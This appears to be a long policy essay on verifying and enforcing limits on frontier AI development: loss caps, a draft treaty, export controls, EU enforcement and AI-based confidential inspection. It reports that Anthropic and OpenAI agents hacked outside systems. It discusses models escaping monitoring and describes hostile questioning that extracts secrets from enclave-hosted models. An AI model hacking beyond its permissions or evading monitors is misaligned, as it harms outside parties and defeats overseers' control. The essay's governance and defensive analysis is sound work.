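Governments could limit a model's capabilities rather than the compute used to train it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Better algorithms reduce the loss just as more compute does, so this limit would not become obsolete as quickly as a limit on compute.

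OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. But improvement in the models' scores on capability tests did not speed up as much, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, and researchers disagree about why.

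Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of capability because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Kaplan's figures, as reported by Radar Digital, show how much this stage can add. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own alignment risks.

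Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think developers could manipulate the perplexity measure (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). A company might train a model that does badly on the official test but is very capable otherwise. Skilled auditors would have to read the training code and data, and try to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was a way to evade the limit or a genuine improvement.

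A limit on loss would also let companies keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If the agreement ended or a company broke it, that company could quickly make up the lost progress, and others might steal the unused discoveries. Larsen and colleagues would prefer the proposal to include limits on algorithmic research, but they still support it because even a temporary delay gains time and companies could add further limits later.

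Tests of the finished model come closest to measuring the danger itself, since they can show whether it can hack into a network or help build a weapon. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer uses. Secure areas within chips could help by running only software that both sides have approved, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that existing chips could withstand an attack by a powerful state. It also considers the science of testing AI too immature to verify many important properties. Compute can be measured during training, but a test can take place only once a model exists, which may be too late if the model can already escape or someone steals it.

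Anthropic proposes combining several measures. Radar Digital lists tests of a model's final capabilities and of its ability to escape monitoring, and an assessment of how much AI contributes to building its successors, with embedded evaluators taking part. This combination would be harder to manipulate than any single measure, but a treaty would also need a rule for cases where the measures give conflicting results.

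### Checking limits on research

If better algorithms are the main source of progress, an agreement may have to restrict research as well as training, and research is much harder to check. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

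However, researchers also have to find out which ideas still work at a large scale, and those experiments are more visible. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. Someone who tried it only on a few chips might discard it. Davidson doubts that this effect would greatly slow rapidly accelerating AI research at a company with plenty of compute. It would be a greater obstacle for a secret group with little compute.

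Inspectors could therefore check how much compute a company spends on research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. Cutting C to a tenth while keeping L the same would reduce progress to about 35% of its former speed. But a company could get back to its former speed by increasing its research labour about 6.6 times, which might be easy if AI systems did the work. A limit on research compute would therefore work best if it also covered the compute that runs those AI researchers.

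Inspectors checking compliance with a limit on AI development have to separate research from ordinary service to customers. This is difficult because an AI writing code for a customer and one improving its own successor do similar work on similar chips. Reinforcement learning also looks like serving customers, since both involve generating large numbers of answers. Slow links between groups of chips might prevent conventional large training runs but still allow some of this research.

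Checking a limit on how much research AI does by itself would require a measure of that share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers one, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outsider can investigate AI's role in research if a company cooperates. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half if one allows for the company's additional research compute.

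With estimates this far apart, inspectors could not tell whether a company had stayed within a fixed limit on AI's contribution. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgment, and a rival government might not. A limit on something simpler, such as the number of chips used to run AI systems that do research, would leave less room for interpretation.

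Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support restrictions on research. Inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Companies could register their research plans in advance, and inspectors could review code or monitor employees' work computers. Some of these methods are already used in other industries, while others, such as better lie detectors, would need research and might not work. Scher also acknowledges that some may prove undesirable. Reading employees' messages is far more intrusive than monitoring a company's chips, and a government could misuse the power to read messages against people who have nothing to do with AI.

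Inspectors would have fairly few people to watch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, and guesses that making the work illegal would reduce the total effort to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. It applies best to people with careers and reputations to lose. AI systems that do research have neither, and anyone with the model and enough hardware can copy them. These systems should be easier to monitor than people if they run in a declared data centre, because few people would object to inspectors reading everything an AI system writes. But if a capable AI researcher can run on an ordinary computer, inspectors have little chance of finding every copy.

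## Compute controls and penalties for violations

Detecting a forbidden training run makes people safer only if someone then stops it. Governments can deny the violator the means to continue, for example by withholding chips or shutting down a data centre, or they can punish the violator with fines, sanctions or a retaliatory attack. Unlike denial, punishment works only on someone who expects it and wants to avoid it, and a developer who thinks AGI is a few weeks away may regard a fine as trivial. Punishment can also be slow. Years of sanctions have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. If the breakout time is a few weeks, the threat of sanctions may deter a violation, but imposing them will not stop one already under way.

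In early December 2026, the United States had binding powers over chip exports, and the European Union had them over AI products. Neither had a law capping the size or capability of the models companies could train. The main proposals for enforcing a halt would go much further.

### A treaty with a low limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most detailed treaty draft so far. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The draft's fifteen articles describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

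| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of models older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
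| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 that leading American models needed or approached in 2026. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model that predates the draft, would have broken it with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own a forbidden cluster. Even under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

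Members would have 120 days to find all their larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

A low compute limit becomes less effective if training methods keep improving. At the rates discussed earlier, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24 in roughly two and a half to four years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, help developers train outside monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Each member would have to penalize researchers in its territory who broke the ban.

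### Who decides, and how fast

If one member suspects another of hiding a training run, the draft's dispute procedure requires the suspect to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can then order an inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours. These steps can take up to six days, plus the time the council takes to decide, though a member can also request an inspection immediately.

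At the training speed assumed earlier, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days, possibly before the inspectors arrived, but would need more than nine months to reach 10^26. The low limit therefore gives the coalition time to respond, as long as AGI takes far more than 10^24 FLOP. The coalition would lose that time if better algorithms brought the requirement down to the limit.

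After finding a violation, the council can impose closer monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. But it acts only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites.

Scher and colleagues partly get around this veto. Each of the two countries would run its own intelligence effort, with access to everything the coalition learns. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could also take "protective actions" alone, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These should be a last resort and proportionate to the threat. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and stop once the threat was gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country whose data centre has just been bombed may not keep that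 promise, so enforcement against either of the two strongest members depends on what the other would dare to do.

Open defiance would leave the least time to respond. A country that expelled the inspectors and took over data centres with a million H100s could, in principle, perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. The draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to surrender or disable all its covered chips in the meantime, but a government that has decided to race is unlikely to comply.

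Scher and colleagues discuss stronger safeguards, such as having the United States and China install switches in each other's clusters that could permanently disable them, or put important hardware in third countries that could confiscate it. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. The draft lets the chips and factories stay in use because existing AI is valuable, and because Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough. This choice accounts for much of the draft's weakness against a sudden breach.

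### Switches and shared control

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing as much enforcement as possible before a violation happens. It compares this to employers withholding tax from wages, which is easier than collecting the tax from people who have already spent the money. Its "Compute Pause Button" would be a set of controls at different points in the supply chain. Governments would limit the production and export of chips, keep a global registry of them and check who buys them. The hardware would be built to stop at a set amount of training, or to run only with a valid licence. Regulators would still seize illegal chips and fine data centres, but mainly when the earlier controls had failed.

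A licence is a good answer to sudden defiance, because the chips stop when nobody renews it. It would have to limit operations as well as time, because a million H100s could perform more than 10^27 FLOP during a month-long licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some controls, especially those that modify hardware, are not ready. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate of two to five years for versions that could resist a capable state trying to cheat in secret.

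A licensing system also needs a body to issue the licences. One proposal would concentrate most of the world's advanced compute in a few secure facilities under an international organization. The organization could deny access to anyone who broke the rules, and member states would have their own ways of stopping dangerous work, from collective off-switches to military intervention in an extreme case. European countries could found the organization without waiting for the United States and China.

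How well a shared switch works depends on its voting rule. If all five members of the body controlling it had to agree to a shutdown, a violator could refuse. If any one member could order a shutdown, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake or to extort something, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be almost 10% a year. Requiring four of the five to agree would prevent one violator from vetoing a shutdown and one government from using the switch for blackmail. But the country that hosts a facility might still seize it and try to disable the switch. A body founded without the two leading powers would also start with few of the most important chips.

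### Threats outside a treaty

States can threaten an AI project without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. The threat of sabotage should make states hesitate to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the leading powers are already in this situation. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines this deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and with competition between states.

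Unlike a treaty, this approach can be used against a target that hasn't signed anything. But rivals have no agreed limit, so each has to guess which projects the other will tolerate. A government might attack harmless research, or wait too long for clearer evidence. The treaty draft includes the same threat, but it specifies the limits and gives the accused some opportunity to explain.

Sabotage may also only gain time. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Even so, both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. An AI company can recover more easily than a centrifuge plant if it has kept copies of its models and code elsewhere.

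Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development, possibly through tighter chip controls, and offer to drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries pace their development. The threat is meant to work before an agreement exists, so it could influence a country that refuses to join a treaty and therefore isn't subject to its penalties. Withholding chips is also less likely than a missile strike to start a war, and a government can do it gradually.

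But China can apply pressure too. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes a relaxation of American chip controls to fear of trade disruption. If Washington gave way for that reason, Beijing may doubt that the United States would hold out in a longer dispute over AI safety. An American threat also gives China a reason to slow down only if China believes that the United States would then drop the threat and slow down too.

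### What governments can already enforce

The strongest existing tool is American control over chip exports, which Washington has gradually expanded since October 2022. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from renting computing power abroad that they are barred from importing, according to the Commerce Department bureau responsible for it (BIS, 2026).

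Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires exporters to obtain a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations. It removes most of an older rule, including a category for controlling exports of AI model weights.

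"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, they would take 38 days to reach the treaty draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP and about ten years to reach 10^26. The limit counts linked data centres together, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's work across them. The rule could still greatly reduce the rented compute that ServerNews put at the equivalent of a million H100s. It restricts who may use the chips but not how dangerous the resulting AI may be, so an American company can train whatever it likes on the same hardware.

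American policy has also been inconsistent. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). That December it approved more powerful chips for a 25% share, which FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* calls a "pay-to-play scheme". Eleven months later it tightened the rules on renting chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls robustly, and predicts something in between. Violators will fear penalties less if they think they can pay to avoid them.

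No American law yet requires location tracking for chips. But *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, finds that large-scale smuggling undermines the export controls. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose between methods such as inspections and location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, reported that Nvidia had privately said it could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). Nvidia did not comment.

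Legislators were negotiating over the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip measures that committee members wanted to include (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Even if the act passes, the department will have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) also objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence.

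Export controls can also affect American AI companies. In July 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US official behind the Pax Silica technology partnership, said that brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were meant to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the lead*). In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Losing foreign customers would hurt a company that depends on them, but would not stop it from training a dangerous model at home.

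The European Union has the broadest powers over AI models themselves. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that, since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. A company might accept that fine to win the race to AGI, but losing the European market could cost it more.

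Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report from December 4, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after their agents had hacked outside systems. The cases would test whether the law covers accidents during development. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* noted that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such testing from the law. If they are right, the Commission may have to wait to act until a company offers a model for sale, even though the model can be dangerous before then.

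The closest American equivalent to a halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a new federal department. Congress had not passed it by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

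### Would China accept a permanent second place?

Salib thinks export controls make any deal harder to sell, because their purpose is to keep China behind, and Chinese officials may assume that a pause has the same purpose. Beijing has denounced the proposed American chip laws as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion writer recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the Americans and Soviets had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons, to which the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

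The treaty draft offers China formal equality, with a veto for each country and the same limits on both. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, though in practice the draft might preserve part of it. Americans could keep using their strongest existing models, while the ban on new training above 10^24 FLOP would stop China from building equivalents. The United States would also have more chips to run those models on. The gap in models is fairly small, since in December Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. Sharing access to existing models and some of the computing capacity could reduce China's disadvantage, and might achieve more than another threat.

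### Could enforcement start a war?

Scher and colleagues answer that military force would be a last resort, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies keeping it available. They also think describing the threat openly makes a misunderstanding less likely. These are good arguments for stating the limits in advance, but attacking a nuclear-armed country would still be dangerous, and a government that puts the risk of extinction at 1% will weigh the danger of war differently.

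The precedents in the draft, including the strikes on Iran and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, were all attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, so they give little reason to think that the United States would bomb a data centre in China, or that China would bomb one in the United States. Cyberattacks and remote shutdowns carry less risk of escalation, so the case for building shutdown switches into the hardware is strongest for the most powerful members.

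### Do export controls teach rivals to do without?

Buyers who cannot rely on American chips have more reason to make their own, but China began building its own supply chain long before the American restrictions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). When the United States reopened sales in December 2025, FDD noted reports that the Chinese authorities would limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidies. China evidently wanted independence whether or not the United States would sell to it.

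The controls may still have made that effort more urgent, though the available evidence is not enough to tell by how much. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, which suggests that withholding chips will remain effective for some years. Withholding them is less useful as a penalty, because a country that already cannot buy the best chips cannot be threatened with losing them. The United States could offer to lift the controls in exchange for verified restraint, but it has less to offer each time it sells access for a share of the revenue.

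### What about chips already sold?

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should control existing chips as well as new sales, even though new chips will soon outnumber existing ones. They reason that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If 30,000 H100s are enough for a dangerous training run today, they will still be enough when the world has ten times as many chips.

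AI chips usually have a useful life of only a few years, so an embargo gradually weakens a holdout that cannot replace them. But better algorithms may increase the holdout's capability faster than the loss of chips reduces it. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after three years a holdout that had lost 90% of its chips could still train a model that once needed about 22 times its original hardware. An embargo therefore has to be combined with limits on research or followed quickly by a search for the chips already in use.

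### Tools that reach holdouts

| Tool | Holdouts it can reach | Holdouts it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Anyone who needs foreign chips or chipmaking machines | Countries with their own chips, smugglers' customers |
| Cutting off rented compute | Developers who train in foreign data centres | Developers with their own hardware |
| Fines and market bans | Companies that want customers in the countries concerned | Military projects and models that nobody sells |
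| Sanctions and trade restrictions | States that depend on trade | Isolated states, or a state that expects AGI to make up the loss |
| Sabotage and force | Projects that others can find and dare to attack | Hidden groups, and probably nuclear-armed states |

Export controls have the widest reach because so few companies can make the hardware. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors for AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them, and two or three companies make most of the required memory. A handful of governments could therefore keep most countries from acquiring a large new cluster, whether or not those countries had joined an agreement. The treaty draft uses this as an incentive to join by allowing only members to own large clusters and buy new AI chips.

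China is the most important exception because it makes some of its own chips and has nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Together, the two could stop almost any other large project by denying it hardware. Neither has a comparably safe way to stop the other, so a halt needs both to agree. They also could not do much about a small group that downloads a capable model and improves it on a few ordinary servers.

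## Using AI to inspect AI development

AI could do three jobs for an agreement. As an analyst, it would search satellite images, chip sales and computer logs for signs of cheating. As a confidential inspector, it would read a developer's secrets and tell the other side only whether the developer had complied. As a designer, it would help people create better monitoring devices, proofs and treaty terms. Narrow tools can already do some of the analyst's work, while confidential inspectors exist only as research prototypes. AI is good at parts of the designer's job, but in 2026 it also proved able to weaken the kind of code verification relies on.

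### The analyst

Human inspectors can examine only a small part of the evidence. Uppsala University (2026) reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, a little over two per facility. Monitoring an AI agreement would also produce continuous records from many thousands of chips, far more than people could read unaided.

Even a mediocre AI model could save inspectors a lot of work. Suppose satellites photograph 10,000 large buildings, five of which hide a data centre. A model that detects 80% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would narrow the search to about 104 buildings, four of which hide a data centre. Each building on the list would still be 96% likely to be a false alarm.

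Nuclear experts have proposed something similar. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* responds to the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, and to Russia's opposition to intrusive inspections. It suggests that AI could help detect, classify and count nuclear bombers in optical and radar images. The countries would cooperate by opening missile silos when a satellite passes, or by painting codes on mobile launchers. By the report's own account, this would not remove all uncertainty. The approach would work less well for AI, because data centres have no equivalent of a silo door that can be opened for a satellite, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers.

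Better analysis can also reduce the number of intrusive inspections an agreement needs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts the dispute over how many inspections a complete nuclear test ban needed. The dispute mattered because seismologists could not reliably tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. With better instruments, the Americans would have had fewer suspicious tremors to investigate.

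The best candidates for this work are narrow models that people can test. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes one that would estimate the size of a very small nuclear test from the radiation it leaves behind. The inspecting side controls the training and can adapt it to each case. Because the model estimates only one quantity, inspectors can check its estimates against known examples. They would combine the result with other evidence, such as satellite images of preparations at the test site.

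General-purpose models are harder to rely on. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) warns that models trained on images and text have seen few examples from the defence domain. Data centres are more familiar to these models than missile launchers, but a data centre disguised as a warehouse may not be. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* gives another reason for caution. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 25 of them about arms control, and asked every version of each question five times. All five answers matched for only 43% of the questions about escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea.

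The benchmark tested policy advice, not the analysis of evidence, and stronger models have since replaced several of those it used. Giving different countries different advice may also be reasonable, but an analyst should read a power meter the same way whichever country is accused. The parties could remove names from the data and repeat each analysis several times. They could also ask whether a site's power use matches its declared work, which can be checked, rather than whether its owner is cheating.

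### An inspector that reports only a verdict

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using an AI model as an intermediary between parties who do not trust each other. Their simplest example is two people who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The two agree on a model, an exact question, the form of the input (two whole numbers) and the only permitted answers ("first" or "second"). Each then gives the model a number for their wealth, and the model outputs who is richer and retains nothing.

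Governments could use the same procedure to check compliance with the treaty draft's ban on research that makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train. They would first agree on a model and a question, such as whether any project in a company's records is mainly meant to make training cheaper. They would also agree that the model may answer only "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

Next, they would put the model in a sealed environment. This could be a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Shumailov and colleagues also imagine a purpose-built machine inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Inspectors would X-ray the machine and compare it with its blueprints.

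Both sides then supply encrypted data, which only the sealed environment can decrypt. The company provides its research records. The other government can add its own secrets, such as intelligence about a suspected project, without revealing how much it knows. The model compares the two, and a separate program blocks any output except the permitted answers.

Finally, the environment erases the model's working state so nothing from this inspection can leak into the next. Shumailov and colleagues report that the enclaves in Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not guarantee this by themselves. Operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on again after each use.

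This procedure could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because a one-word verdict comes close to the ideal case in Coe and Vaynman's model, where inspectors learn only whether a state is arming. Inspectors used such an instrument under the INF Treaty, when they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the detector told the missiles apart by their neutron radiation.

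The detector measured a physical quantity that experts on both sides could check independently, whereas an AI model's reading of research records is a judgement. Repeated questions can also reveal a secret that no single answer would. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so twenty well-chosen questions are enough to identify one number out of a million, such as exactly how many chips a company owns. The parties would therefore need a short, fixed list of questions.

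The model can also check only what the parties give it, so inspectors would still need chip counts and network taps to catch a company that left a forbidden project out of its records. The accused could easily deny a bare "yes", so the parties could agree in advance that a "yes" leads to a visit by human inspectors, who would gather evidence that everyone can examine.

### Comparison with cryptographic proof

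Cryptography offers two established ways of checking a secret. In multi-party computation, several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. Both give a mathematical guarantee that a trusted model cannot match, but only for questions that someone can state precisely.

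| Method | What it provides | What it costs | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | The correct answer to a precise question | Grows with the size of the calculation; very slow for language models | The mathematics, and in some versions that the parties do not collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof that a precise claim is true | Often cheap to check, but expensive to produce for large calculations | The mathematics |
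| Ordinary program in an enclave | Evidence that the agreed program ran unaltered | Little more than running it normally | The chip's maker and the program |
| AI model in an enclave | A probably correct answer to a loosely worded question | Seconds per answer in one prototype | The chip's maker, the model and the limits on its output |

A cryptographic proof or an ordinary program is better than an AI model for checking whether a training run used more than 10^25 FLOP. But nobody can write an exact formula for whether a project "aims mainly" at cheaper training, so a model may be the only confidential way to judge that, apart from a human whom both sides trust.

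Running a language model under full cryptographic protection is possible but extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that needs about five minutes to produce each token, or fragment of a word, with a small model. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before giving its verdict, the inspection would take about three and a half days. By comparison, an enclave typically slows a model by less than 7%.

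Duddu and He built a working version of the enclave approach on an H100, with three small open-weight models. The system answered questions about a confidential document, found what several private collections had in common, and searched a private database. They trained each model to resist attempts to extract sensitive details. A second model then checked every answer for leaks, and a third rewrote any answer that failed the check. The hardware signed a record of which model had processed which data. Answering took two to three seconds, checking took nine more, and rewriting took another 29. The signed records added less than 0.2% to the running time.

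These protections cut the rate at which hostile questions drew out sensitive details from between 49% and 100% to 4% or less. For questions that asked the model to describe or spell out a secret indirectly, the rate with protections was at most about 5%. The protected models scored up to about five percentage points lower on general knowledge and common-sense tests.

A leak rate of 4% may be acceptable for a customer database, but not for the design of a leading AI model. If each hostile question independently has a 4% chance of success, someone who asks 50 has an 87% chance of learning something secret. The prototype answered in free text, however, and an inspector limited to "yes" or "no" can leak far less. Duddu and He also leave out side channels, such as power use or radio emissions, through which a spy might learn what an enclave is doing without reading its output.

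An AI inspector must reach correct verdicts as well as avoid leaks. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check whether a network's points had been coloured with three colours so that no two linked points matched. An ordinary program can check this perfectly, but the model was right only 35% of the time and recognized just 14% of the valid solutions. An inspector with that error rate would wrongly accuse most honest developers. The model is obsolete, so its score is weak evidence of what AI could do in late 2026. The more useful finding is that the model did better when asked to write a program that checks the colouring. Where a question is precise enough, an AI can write the checking program, both sides can examine it, and the program can do the inspection without the AI.

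### The designer

Several of the unsolved research problems that Baker and colleagues list look well suited to AI. One is comparing a scan of a finished chip with its design to detect any added hidden circuits. Another is reconstructing what a group of chips computed from the data passing between them. A third is recognizing code that a developer has written to fool inspectors who re-run samples. In each case, researchers can generate as many examples as they like, including examples of deliberate cheating, and test whether an AI's solution works.

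Some of the necessary equipment is already in place. In *AI Verification is needed*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that copies network traffic and repeats the calculations. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Both companies have an interest in promoting the field, but designers, whether human or AI, most need published failures to learn from.

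AI could also help write the agreement. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that AI could explore many possible deals and what different coalitions would think of them. AI might also search a draft for loopholes like the one in the INF Treaty's rules on missile tests. Negotiators can read and reject any suggested clause, so they do not have to trust the AI.

Machine-checked proofs offer the same advantage for software. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. If an AI wrote the software for a monitoring device, together with a proof that the software never sends out more than the agreed verdict, American and Chinese engineers could each run the checker themselves. The checker would reject any false step, even if the AI were dishonest.

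Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, observes that many of the exciting recent results in AI mathematics came with either a machine-checkable proof or an example that anyone could check by computer. It also warns that a proof is useful only if it proves the right statement, and that checking the statement often takes a human expert. A proof about the device's software would not rule out a hidden radio on its circuit board. The engineers would still have to agree on what the device must never do, and then make sure the physical device matched the one in the proof.

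### When AI weakens the tools

The HAWK digital signature scheme, a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. A group of agents running the Claude Mythos Preview model had found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who guided them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

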